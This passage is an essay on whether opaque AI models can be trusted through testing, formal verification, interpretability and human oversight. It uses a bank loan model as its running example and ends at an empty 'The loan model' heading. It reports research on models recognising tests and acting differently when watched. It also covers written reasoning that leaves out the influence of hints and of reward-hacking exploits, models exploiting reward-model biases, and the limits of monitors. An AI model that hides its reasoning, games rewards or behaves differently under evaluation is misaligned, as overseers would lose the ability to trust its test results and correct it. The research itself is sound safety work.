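The calculation with (1 − p)ⁿ applies only if the tests are a random sample of the inputs the model will receive. Suppose the model is always wrong about people paid in a foreign currency, who make up 1 in 1,000 of the bank's past applicants. A random sample of 299 past applications has a 74% chance of including none of them. If the bank then opens a branch near a border, where one applicant in five is paid in a foreign currency, the failure rate there will be at least 20%. Fraudsters cause a similar problem because they don't choose their applications at random.

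The system also has to stay the same after testing. Littlewood and Strigini warn that trying to fix one fault can introduce another, possibly a worse one, so engineers need a long new run without failures before they can trust the repaired program. Retraining a network may change every weight, and the old test results would then describe a model that the bank no longer uses. Even a change of settings can matter. In the study by Kelly and colleagues, GPT-6.2 Astra's strict score was 92.4% at its highest level of reasoning effort but 74.3% at a low one. A bank that tested the model at the high setting and then chose the low one to save money would be relying on results for a setting it doesn't use.

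Finally, the model has to behave the same way in a test as in use. The loan model's only input is the application form, so it will do this unless the test applications look different from real ones. A language model's input may include instructions, documents and earlier messages, which can contain signs of a test. The written reasoning of recent language models often mentions the possibility of a test.

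A perfect test record could be worthless if a model can recognise tests. Suppose one model behaves well everywhere, while another behaves well only when it recognises a test. If the second model recognises every test, both will pass them all. A tester who starts out thinking there is a 10% chance of having the second model should still think so after 299 successful tests, or three million. If the second model fails to recognise one test in ten, and behaves in those tests as it would in real use, only about 30 of the 299 tests provide any information about its real behaviour. The tester would need about 3,000 tests to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100.

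A model that classifies an input as a likely test may still give the same answer it would have given otherwise, and it may also mistake real use for a test. But testers can no longer assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. They can build tests from real requests and compare the results with records of actual use, although rare failures may not appear in those records either.

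### Proofs instead of samples

Formal verification uses a mathematical proof about every input in a defined set instead of testing a sample, so it doesn't matter whether the model can recognise a test. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out such proofs for a particular network, but finding them can take far too long.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that checking ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means that it belongs to a large family of problems whose solutions are easy to check once someone has found them, but for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Suppose a host wants at least one of three friends to come to dinner, and a, b and c are each 1 if that friend comes and 0 if not. Then a single ReLU unit can calculate

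y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + c)),

which is 1 if the wish comes true and 0 otherwise. For a friend who should stay away, the network uses 1 − a instead of a. A puzzle with 50 such wishes becomes a network that adds up 50 values of y, and the puzzle has a solution only if some input makes the total 50. A method that could quickly check every network would therefore quickly solve every puzzle of this kind, which nobody knows how to do.

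Some individual networks may still be manageable. Katz and colleagues studied 45 small networks from a prototype system that tells drones how to avoid other aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLU units and gave one of five pieces of advice, such as "strong left" or "clear of conflict". Engineers had previously tested this kind of system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a dangerous case could always lie between the ones they tried.

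The 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of states, but the Reluplex program avoids checking most of them. It searches for an input that would break the rule, temporarily letting some units have inconsistent values. It corrects these values step by step, and considers a unit's two states separately only if repeated corrections fail. If every possibility leads to a contradiction, no such input exists and the rule holds.

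The program proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations where another aircraft is directly ahead. It proved a rule about distant, slow aircraft for 41 networks but ran out of time on the other four, and the proofs took more than four days of computing in total. It also found an input for which one network gave the wrong advice, and the engineers planned to retrain that network.

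By 2026, researchers were attempting to verify much larger networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks involving networks with up to 138 million weights. That was the largest network in the competition, not the largest that a program could fully verify. The tasks typically cover only a small range of inputs. In many of them, the program has to show that tiny changes to one photograph can't change its label. For Dana, a proof like this would show that small changes to her details would not change the bank's decision, but it would not cover the next applicant.

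The competition also included two image classifiers that, like current language models, were transformers. Because transformers are so hard to verify, these had only two or three layers and about 70,000 weights. A language model with a billion weights is more than 14,000 times as large. So for now, proofs are realistic for the bank's model if it is small, but not for the general behaviour of a large language model.

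The checking programs need checking as well. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, did most of the work on the program that came second in the competition, and two researchers directed it. The organisers gave ten points for a correct answer and took away 150 for a wrong one, which discourages guessing but can't guarantee that a program has no faults. Rounding is another problem, because a proof may assume exact arithmetic while a real computer rounds its numbers. The reliability chain that Durán and Formanek described therefore remains when a proof replaces a test.

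### Writing down what is acceptable

Littlewood and Strigini point out that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, not to the product in the real world. A proof that the loan model ignores ethnicity would be valuable, but it would not reveal that a clerk had left a digit out of Dana's income.

The written rule can also be wrong. Katz and colleagues checked whether "clear of conflict" could ever be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft was far away and much slower, and found that it could in 35 networks. They later judged this acceptable because the networks were strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, which might have been to turn. The proof program had checked the rule correctly, but the rule prohibited behaviour the engineers were willing to accept.

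Some useful rules are easy to state mathematically. The bank could require that, all else equal, a higher income never raises an applicant's estimated risk. The 2026 competition included rules of this type for networks used in databases. A rule such as "the answer is not misleading" is much harder to state this way.

Another task in the competition gets around this difficulty by using a second network. One network draws a road with a car at a requested distance, and the second estimates the distance from the picture. It is easy to write down the rule that the estimate must be close to the request. But a proof would show only that the two networks agree, not that the picture really shows a car at that distance. Similarly, if the bank used a second model to define which of a chatbot's answers were misleading, it could at best prove that the chatbot would never give an answer the second model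 classified as misleading.

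## How much of a model's reasoning can now be read from inside?

Tests and proofs can show what a model does without showing why. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes that the conventional wisdom for decades was that models were inscrutable black boxes and nobody could find out why they did what they did. Premise 3 is the weaker claim that, for many outputs of large models, nobody currently knows why the model produced them.

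Researchers can look for the reason behind an output by fitting a simple formula to the model's outputs, asking the model for its own account, or examining its internal activity. Any of these might yield the explanation "your debts were too high", but they give very different grounds for believing that it reflects how the model produced the output.

### A formula fitted to the outputs

An engineer who wants to explain Dana's estimate of 0.31 without looking inside the network can make several slightly altered copies of her application, run each through the model, and find the straight line that best fits the results. The line's slope for each detail serves as a measure of how much that detail mattered.

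This works with any model, but the line describes the outputs, not the calculations behind them. The invented network's estimate, for example, is the larger of two risks, one based on Dana's debts and one on her district, both 0.31. Suppose each extra £1,000 of debt adds 0.01 to the first risk.

| Change in debts | −£2,000 | −£1,000 | none | +£1,000 | +£2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.33 |

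If d is the change in thousands of pounds, the best line is

estimate = 0.316 + 0.005 × d,

which is never wrong by more than 0.006 in this range. It implies that Dana would get below the cut-off of 0.25 by paying off a little over £13,000. In fact her estimate would stay at 0.31 because of her district.

Explanations of this kind also omit details to stay short. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a mortgage model that uses a hundred details about each applicant. A list of all hundred, with the network's weights, would help nobody, so the explanation names only the one or two most important. But the rest also contributed to the decision, and a model that used only the top two might have produced a different one.

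### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Language models are hard to read from inside because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by training a substitute for part of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. The substitute has 30 million units, which they call features. Only a few are active at once, and many respond to something a person can name, such as Texas. The researchers then traced which features strengthened or weakened others on the way to an output.

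The substitute is an imperfect copy, so a trace is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers changed the original model's activity. Given a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model correctly produced "Austin". The trace ran from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model produced "Sacramento". This is good evidence that a step about the state contributed to the answer, although the trace also showed a direct connection from Dallas to Austin.

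For the sum 36 + 59, the trace showed two routes running in parallel:

- *The rough route* combined "something near 36" with "something near 60" and arrived at a sum near 92.
- *The exact route* dealt only with the last digits. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

Neither route is enough alone, but the closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the right answer.

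The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Children learn this method at school, but the trace for this conversation showed the same two routes as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add through the corrections that training made to its weights.

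The reply is a good justification, since anyone can use the school method to check that 95 is right. But it doesn't accurately describe how the model produced the answer, which matters to someone who wants to predict mistakes. A person who uses the school method may forget to carry the 1. With the model's two routes, a bad rough estimate could cause an error even when there is nothing to carry. For example, if the rough route put 31 + 52 near 77, the closest number ending in 3 would be 73 instead of 83.

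The trace also showed that the machinery the model used for the school sum helps it to date scientific papers, though its reply gave no hint of this. The feature for "6 plus 9" was active when the model was completing a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out around 1960, so adding 36 to 1959 gives the year of publication, 1995. When the researchers replaced that feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the model's prediction changed to 1998.

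These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only a small part of what the model was doing. It also doesn't explain why the model used some words of the prompt and not others.

### Hints that the written reasoning leaves out

The reasoning that many recent models write out before they answer can be misleading, although it seems to offer a better account than one requested afterwards. In one case, Lindsey and colleagues asked a model to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, though it had no evident way of calculating the cosine. The prompt added that the user had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. A trace of the model's internal computation showed it dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8, which it then presented as the cosine. When the researchers changed the user's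 answer, the working changed to match. When they replaced the cosine with an easy step, the square root of 64, the model got 8 whatever the user had suggested.

In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often written reasoning leaves out an influence of this kind. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. In a further experiment, models learned to earn rewards by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. They exploited it on more than 99% of the questions, but in most of the settings tested their reasoning mentioned the exploit less than 2% of the time.

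A rate of 25% makes silence weak evidence. Suppose a hint changes one answer in ten, and Marcus reads some reasoning that doesn't mention one. The chance that a hint changed the answer is still

(0.1 × 0.75) / (0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9) ≈ 7.7%,

so reading the reasoning has barely reduced it. However, these hints were simple enough for a model to use without writing anything down. If a model can solve a problem only by writing out the intermediate steps, the steps have to contain some of what produced the answer.

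That safeguard is getting weaker. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. As models improve, their written reasoning may therefore reveal less about why they produce their answers.

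### Translating activations into sentences

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that examines a language model's activations instead of relying on the model's own account of its reasoning. Activations are long lists of numbers that the model calculates at each token (a word or part of a word). The researchers train one copy of the model to describe such a list in English, and a second copy to reconstruct the list from the description alone.

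Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains the reason for the second copy. Nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so nobody can check a description directly, but a description that allows an accurate reconstruction must have preserved a lot of information. The score is

1 − (error of the reconstruction) / (error of always guessing the average list),

with both errors squared and averaged over many activations. Guessing the average would score 0 and a perfect reconstruction 1. The descriptions reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

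The score can be high even if the English is false, because the two copies might develop a private code in which the words carry hidden information. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

They also checked claims about the text the model was processing, which anyone can verify. Many were false. For example, one description of a passage on Korean history mentioned a chronicle that the passage did not name. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about details, and true claims were more likely to recur at neighbouring tokens. But the rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training, so more training of the same kind may not remove them. False claims about the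 model's calculations would be much harder to catch than false claims about the text.

Other methods can sometimes confirm a description. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a tool to solve an arithmetic problem, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had already calculated 491 before using the tool, and a trace of its features supported this.

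The method can also reveal signs that a model has recognised a test, which would make its test results less trustworthy. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied it to 16 sets of test conversations. In 10 sets, the descriptions pointed to the model recognising the test in more than 5% of conversations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned this in its written output. The method also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding conversations, both about designing tests. Rewriting the test prompts to look more realistic tended to lower the rate, as expected if the descriptions track something real.

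But on a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the method detected recognition less often than it appeared in the model's written output. The researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from each long answer and probably missed the relevant ones. Sampling is hard to avoid because the method generates about 500 tokens to describe each activation. Describing a whole 10,000-token conversation would take five million tokens, and the researchers consider the method impractical for much longer conversations.

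Researchers have trained models to answer questions about activations, as in *LatentQA*. An engineer can then ask directly whether a model is using an applicant's district, but the wording of a question can suggest an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built such a system, slight rewording of the questions changed its scores by up to 10 percentage points, and its answers sometimes included invented reasons stated with complete confidence. Simpler tools are less able to invent answers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe one in *Circuits Updates* that uses a fixed linear calculation at each layer to read out concepts the model is representing, though they present it as work in progress.

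### The retreat from a complete account

Anthropic's interpretability team originally hoped to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. In December 2026 Lindsey wrote that a complete account had proved difficult, and that the team now gives priority to safety work that could bring benefits within 18 months. Anthropic already bases monitors of its deployed models on tools that translate activations into text. The team judges that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

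Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's move away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems whose solutions it can test. Two teams with good access to large models and strong reasons to want a full explanation have both turned to more limited goals. Their decisions are better evidence about the near future than the hopes of either team's critics or supporters, though they don't prove that a full explanation is impossible.

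The company Goodfire is more optimistic. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises Goodfire's claim that individual units are easier to interpret than most researchers had assumed. Most units respond in only one kind of context, and silencing the weakest 92% of their activity raised a network's loss by just 2.9%. testingthewaters admires the work but points out that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether it applies to those laboratories' unpublished designs. The average loss would also hardly change if the silenced activity mattered for only one applicant in 10,000, and that applicant may be the one who needs an explanation.

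### Can an explanation be both accurate and short?

Yampolskiy argues that the difficulty is permanent for advanced AI. He defines unexplainability as the impossibility of explaining certain decisions in a way that is "both 100% accurate and comprehensible". A full copy of the network would be accurate but useless as an explanation, and anything simpler would leave out factors that contributed to the decision.

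To support this, Yampolskiy compares explaining a decision to compressing a file without losing information. There are 2ᴺ different strings of N zeros and ones but only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter strings, counting the empty one, so no lossless method can shorten every string of length N. He reasons that if such a string can represent any decision together with the model and data behind it, some decisions will have no explanation shorter than the full string.

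The counting is correct, but it shows only that some strings can't be compressed, not that any actual model's decisions are among them. Training tends to produce regularities, which make compression possible. An example is the single feature that helps with both sums and journal references. Yampolskiy also requires an explanation to keep only the information relevant to the decision, which may be far less than the whole model contains.

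An explanation can be accurate and still leave things out. Suppose a mortgage model refuses anyone with an estimate of 0.25 or more, and two details in Dana's application keep her estimate at 0.27 or above, whatever the other 98 details are. The sentence "these two details were enough for a refusal" is then accurate and easy to understand. For a small network, the kind of program that checks aircraft software might be able to prove it.

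Other decisions may have no such explanation. If each of the hundred details adds 0.0031 to the estimate, the total is 0.31, and it takes at least 81 of them to reach the cut-off for a refusal. Few people could judge whether 81 details together were good reasons. Yampolskiy's worry is justified in cases like this one, but we can't work out how common they are by counting strings, because that depends on the particular model.

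He considers whether an AI could restrict itself to decisions it can explain, and rejects the idea because some of those decisions would be worse. That is a drawback, but it doesn't make the restriction impossible. A bank might accept a few more defaults so that it can give its customers reasons for its decisions.

In their survey *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) list unexplainability as not proved. They say the argument depends on treating an explanation as a proof, and on further assumptions about honesty or access to the full model. They also list as not proved Yampolskiy's companion claim that people could not understand some accurate explanations. They list another author's version of that claim as proved, but it defines comprehension as the ability to produce a certain kind of proof, which Dana would not need to do to understand why the bank refused her.

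### When part of the reason is enough

Müller observes that people who demand reasons want "justification to an extent", and that the extent depends on what is at stake. A partial explanation may therefore be enough for one purpose and useless for another.

In one of Lindsey and colleagues' examples, a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant had high blood pressure, a headache and pain in the upper right of her abdomen. The model suggested asking about visual disturbances. Several features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active, although the prompt never named it. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model's top suggestion became a question about loss of appetite, which fits a disorder of the bile ducts or gall bladder. A doctor who saw this trace would know which diagnosis had led to the question about vision and could judge whether it was sensible.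 The many other features involved would not matter much for that purpose. However, this was a textbook case, and real patients are often more confusing.

Engineers with a partial explanation can find a bad reason much more easily than they can rule one out. If they trace Dana's refusal to her district and confirm it by experiment, she has grounds for a complaint, even if they understand nothing else about the network. But if they examine a quarter of the network's activity and find no sign of her district, it may still have influenced the estimate through the rest. The bank can't promise from such a search that the model never uses an applicant's district, and complete control would require promises like that.

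### From reading a mechanism to changing it

Lindsey and colleagues tried to remove a bad reason for a model's behaviour. Other researchers had deliberately trained the model to exploit the known biases of a reward model, a program that scores answers during training. One of these biases favoured poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Features related to the biases were active in ordinary conversations, including one that was active in all 100 conversations tested. Suppressing the features reduced the probability that the model would begin such a verse from about 48% to 12%. The features therefore affected the output, but suppressing them didn't eliminate the behaviour.

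The same model had a habit of recommending chocolate, even in soup. The features for the biases played only a small part in this habit, because training had also created more direct routes from recipes to chocolate. Suppressing the features still changed the answer to "vegetables" in the case the researchers tested. But an engineer who found and removed only the hidden aim might leave the direct routes in place, and the habit could return with a different recipe.

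A good description of a model's activations doesn't guarantee a successful repair either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs that Claude Opus 4.6 had planned to end a rhyming couplet with "rabbit" before it began the second line. They edited the description of the activation to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activity. This worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd. When they instead replaced the original activation with one made from the edited description, the rhyme didn't change. The plan may have been spread over several tokens, or had its main effect at another layer. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the network help predict whether changing it will affect behaviour, so naming a feature is not enough to predict what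 changing it will do.

Sometimes the best way to fix a model's behavior is to correct its training data rather than edit the network. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that, well before it answered, the model was representing the user as a native speaker of that language on very slight evidence. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, and they found some in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer. Developers can correct such examples without knowing which weights they affected, but must then retrain and retest the model.

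## What would count as adequate oversight?

Engineers can explain some of a large model's outputs and repair some of its faults, but nobody can yet guarantee that every output will be acceptable. A bank that uses such a model has to rely on oversight, which means watching the model and being able to correct, overrule or stop it. Oversight is adequate if it prevents enough harm for the particular use, even if some errors get through. A spam filter therefore needs less oversight than a loan model does.

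### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. They conclude that a person oversees a system effectively only if four conditions hold:

- *Causal power.* The person can change what the system does or what follows from it. A broken stop button gives nobody this power.
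- *Epistemic access.* The person knows enough to see that a risk is coming and which action would reduce it.
- *Self-control.* The person can choose an action and carry it out, which someone half asleep can't.
- *Fitting intentions.* The person wants to reduce the risk. A racist who oversees university admissions might instead override the high rankings of applicants of colour.

Opacity mainly reduces epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues don't demand perfect knowledge, and much of what they want an overseer to know has little to do with a model's inner workings. For example, Marcus, the loan officer who reviews the model's estimates, can learn what can go wrong and what each possible intervention would do without knowing why the model put Dana's risk at 0.31. But he also needs to know whether 0.31 is one of the wrong estimates, and a faithful explanation might have helped him judge that.

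He can still overrule the model, and the bank can still switch it off. But the model's opacity makes it harder to fix one fault without causing another.

Self-control depends more on the job than on the model. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, which may be so dull that an ordinary person's mind wanders. A full explanation of every turn would not make the job less dull. Intentions don't depend on opacity either, although an unexplained estimate can hide bad intentions, because an officer who dislikes people from Dana's district can say that he followed the model. Employers can also undermine good intentions by requiring a report after every override, since an officer who fears having no good explanation to put in it may stop overriding. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that more satisfying work could encourage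 the right intentions, but accepts that design can't keep out people who mean harm.

The conditions can affect one another. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which people without a meaningful choice felt that they knew less, and had less to do with a drone crash, than people with one. These are only feelings, but an overseer who feels powerless may well stop looking for problems.

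The definition is weak because it requires an overseer to have "sufficient" knowledge and power, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much is sufficient. The four conditions therefore can't settle whether a bank may use an opaque model. They are more useful for finding what the bank's oversight lacks. For example, a better explanation of the estimate won't help Marcus if he has two minutes per file and no authority to approve a loan.

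### Purpose, design and results

Investigators can learn more about a system by studying how people made and used it instead of how it calculates. Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, argues that no system is wholly inscrutable, because somebody chose it for a purpose and had reasons for thinking it was good enough. An investigator can ask who set the requirements, which alternatives they rejected and how they know the finished system meets the requirements. Kroll calls it malpractice if nobody can answer these questions.

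He gives the example of a credit model that learns to judge borrowers by their clothes. Good clothes may correlate with a high income, but wearing them doesn't make anyone creditworthy, and an applicant could borrow a suit. Reviewers of the design should reject such a model however well it predicts.

Kroll would also judge systems by their results, which can reveal problems that no single decision shows. He cites an investigation of COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts, by the news organisation ProPublica. ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly rated Black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white arrestees. Kroll notes that this gap follows mathematically from the two groups' different arrest rates and the requirement that a given score mean the same risk for everybody.

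The same thing can happen with loans. Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two districts, and 100 would default in the first and 300 in the second. In both districts, the model refuses 60% of the people who would default, and half of the people it refuses would have repaid.

| | First district | Second district |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, would have defaulted | 60 | 180 |
| Refused, would have repaid | 60 | 180 |
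| All who would have repaid | 900 | 700 |
| Share of reliable borrowers refused | 6.7% | 25.7% |

A refusal is equally good evidence of risk in both districts, yet a reliable borrower in the second is nearly four times as likely to be refused. Marcus could read a sensible explanation for each of the 480 refusals and never notice this disparity. This supports Kroll's doubt that a right to individual explanations remedies opacity.

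He goes too far, though, in claiming that systems seem inscrutable because people look in the wrong place. Design documents record what people wanted, and training may have produced something else, such as a network that recognises wolves by the snow around them. His argument also works best for a system built for one purpose. A general-purpose language model can do things that nobody listed as a requirement, so there may be no record of why anyone thought it was fit for a particular task.

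### Limiting where an opaque system can act

Robbins (2019), in *AI and the path to envelopment*, would accept many opaque systems if people restrict what those systems can do. He takes the word "envelope" from robotics, where it means the space a robot can reach. A dishwasher works well and safely because it washes dishes inside a closed box. But a humanoid robot at the sink might scrub a non-stick pan with a wire brush or mistake a tablet computer for a plate.

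People can build an envelope for a system without knowing how it gets from an input to an output, but they need to know its training data, its possible inputs and outputs, its function and the boundaries within which it operates. For example, AlphaGo can only produce a legal move in Go, so no input could make it do any harm. Even a machine with spinning blades and swinging hammers might be acceptable in the protected arena of the television show *Robot Wars*.

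An envelope can provide complete control in some cases. If O is the set of outputs that the envelope allows, and S(x) the set of acceptable outputs for an input x, then a controller who can enforce the envelope has complete control whenever

O is contained in S(x) for every x.

This is true of AlphaGo if any legal move is acceptable, but not if it has to win. The method fails when a useful output is right for one input and wrong for another. The loan model has only two outputs, approval and refusal, and each is sometimes a mistake.

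Robbins considers opaque loan decisions unacceptable, although the bank could easily find out all five things about its model. Yet he accepts an opaque program that classifies moles, even though people know no more about it than about the loan model and both programs have two possible outputs. He objects to the loan decisions because someone whose life a refusal affects deserves an explanation. That is a claim about what the bank owes Dana, and it would stand even if the bank's oversight of the model were excellent.

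### Explanations for the overseer and for Dana

An overseer needs explanations to find and correct errors, whereas Dana needs one to understand the refusal and dispute it. A bank can meet one need without meeting the other. If its model were six secret rules, the staff could understand and correct every one, but Dana would learn only that the bank had turned her down. Suppose instead that the bank used a vast network and truthfully told each applicant which changes would have led to approval. Dana would know what to do next, but the bank wouldn't learn from these explanations that it was refusing a quarter of the reliable borrowers in one district.

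The public may also have a claim to explanations. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar, 2022) argues that those who govern others owe explanations mainly to the political community, as well as to the people their decisions affect. Citizens can't hold officials to the rules if they can't tell whether the officials are following them. It can be enough to show a reasonably competent citizen which rules and evidence a system uses, whether it treats like cases alike, and who had the authority to introduce it, without explaining every decision.

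Lazar's example is Robodebt, an automated system that the Australian government used to demand repayment of welfare benefits. It averaged people's incomes over time. Someone who earned nothing and claimed benefits for half the year, then earned $1,000 a week for the other half, would appear to have earned $500 a week while claiming. An explanation of the system showed that it used a rule that should not have been applied. The arithmetic was simple, so the failure had nothing to do with neural networks.

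Lazar also considers the objection that patients would rather have a treatment that works than one that somebody can explain. He replies that medicine has three advantages: trials can measure how well a treatment works, patients have reason to trust their doctors, and doctor and patient both want the patient to recover. Where these advantages are missing, opacity is harder to tolerate. Dana's bank has them only partly. When the bank refuses a reliable borrower, it loses some profit but the borrower may lose a house, and the bank normally never finds out about its mistake.

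Whether a bank governs anybody is debatable, since Dana can apply to another one. The argument that it does is stronger if every bank buys the same score.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act deals with the overseer's needs in Article 14. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As Sterz and colleagues report, the article requires them to enable overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to

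- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for faults;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output; and
- stop it safely.

None of this requires an overseer to know why the model produced a particular output. The article calls for an understanding of what the system can and can't do, which a bank could get largely from tests. Sterz and colleagues criticise the list for mixing a concrete requirement for a stop button with vague requirements for understanding. They also point out that the list never mentions the system's input. The missing digit in Dana's income showed that this gap is serious.

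Article 14 doesn't yet apply to credit assessment. It was due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force six days earlier postponed this to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review.

Under Article 86, if a decision based on a high-risk system's output has a serious adverse effect on someone, that person can ask whoever used the system to explain the part it played and the main elements of the decision. This includes decisions that a person like Marcus makes with the system's help. The starting date is less clear. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) notes that the Act's general date of 2 August 2026 hasn't changed, and Article 86 is not in the chapter that contains the postponed rules, so it may already apply. But the right depends on the Act's high-risk category, and *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator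 AKOS, dates the rules for systems like credit models from December 2027. If a customer relied on Article 86 before then, the company could dispute that it applied.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives customers a right to an explanation of decisions made solely by automated means. Lawyers argued for years about whether this right existed, but the EU's Court of Justice confirmed it in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

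The case began when a mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The firm that assessed her said it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting", and the score it sent her suggested her credit was very good. An Austrian court saw clear signs that this information was false. The court's expert thought the firm should disclose the formula, the values it had assigned to her and a list of other scores that would let her check the calculation.

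The CJEU instead requires a firm to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and challenge the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, so sending Dana the 200,000-page printout wouldn't satisfy the requirement. Complexity doesn't excuse a firm from explaining. If the firm claims trade secrecy, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see.

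However, the CJEU also said that a court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result. A bank can work this out for an opaque model by running altered applications. In the invented network where either Dana's debts or her district was enough for a refusal, the bank could truthfully say that she would have got the loan if both her debts had been lower and her address had been different. She would learn something important and could complain about it, even though nobody had interpreted the network's weights. The legal right may therefore require less than the full rationale, although the bank still has to find the right combination of changes.

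A bank probably can't avoid this duty by asking Marcus to confirm whatever score it buys. The CJEU held in an earlier case that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it, as Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains.

### Where aviation draws the line

Before an accident happens, safety regulators have to decide how much ignorance is acceptable. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance that asks developers for *learning assurance*, which is evidence that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, that their data are representative, and that the model can handle conditions that weren't in its training data. The guidance doesn't require a complete explanation of every network.

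EASA also asks for different explanations for different people. Engineers and accident investigators need detail about the model's inner workings, while a pilot needs a short, relevant explanation in time to act on it. Where developers can't explain the model well enough, they have to reduce the remaining risk in other ways.

The guidance also limited where learned systems could be used, based on the consequences of failure. EASA said it would at first reject them for aircraft components at the two highest assurance levels, which cover failures that could be catastrophic or hazardous. It would accept models trained on unlabelled data only at a much less critical level, because the methods for them are less mature.

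The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, takes a stricter view. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it considers systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. This position is easy to defend for flight controls, but harder for a program that looks for signs of corrosion when an inspector examines the metal anyway.

EASA (2026) makes this distinction for software tools. A tool may need no separate approval if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on an output without that check, the tool needs approval to a level that matches the risk. EASA adds that simply putting a human "in the loop" is not enough.

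### A spam filter

Suppose the bank's complaints office receives 1,000 emails a day, 600 of which are spam. An opaque filter catches 590 of those and wrongly diverts two genuine messages. The overseer needs to know roughly how often the filter diverts genuine messages and where the diverted messages go.

Testing a spam filter is easy because a clerk can usually recognise a genuine message at once. Checking 592 subject lines at two seconds each takes about 20 minutes. Spammers keep changing their methods, but new examples arrive every day, so a decline in the filter's accuracy soon becomes obvious.

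If the filter moves messages to a folder, the clerk can undo a mistake by moving them back, but if it deletes them, Dana's complaint might vanish without anyone knowing. So an opaque filter is acceptable if it only moves messages, but one that deletes them is acceptable only if losing a message wouldn't matter. Robbins lists spam filters among the systems that people have already enveloped, but the folder is an essential part of the envelope.

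Scale can change this verdict. Lazar points out that decisions with little effect on any one person can add up to a great deal of power. One diverted newsletter hardly matters, but an email provider that diverted a political party's messages from millions of inboxes before an election would owe the public an explanation of its rules.

### The loan model

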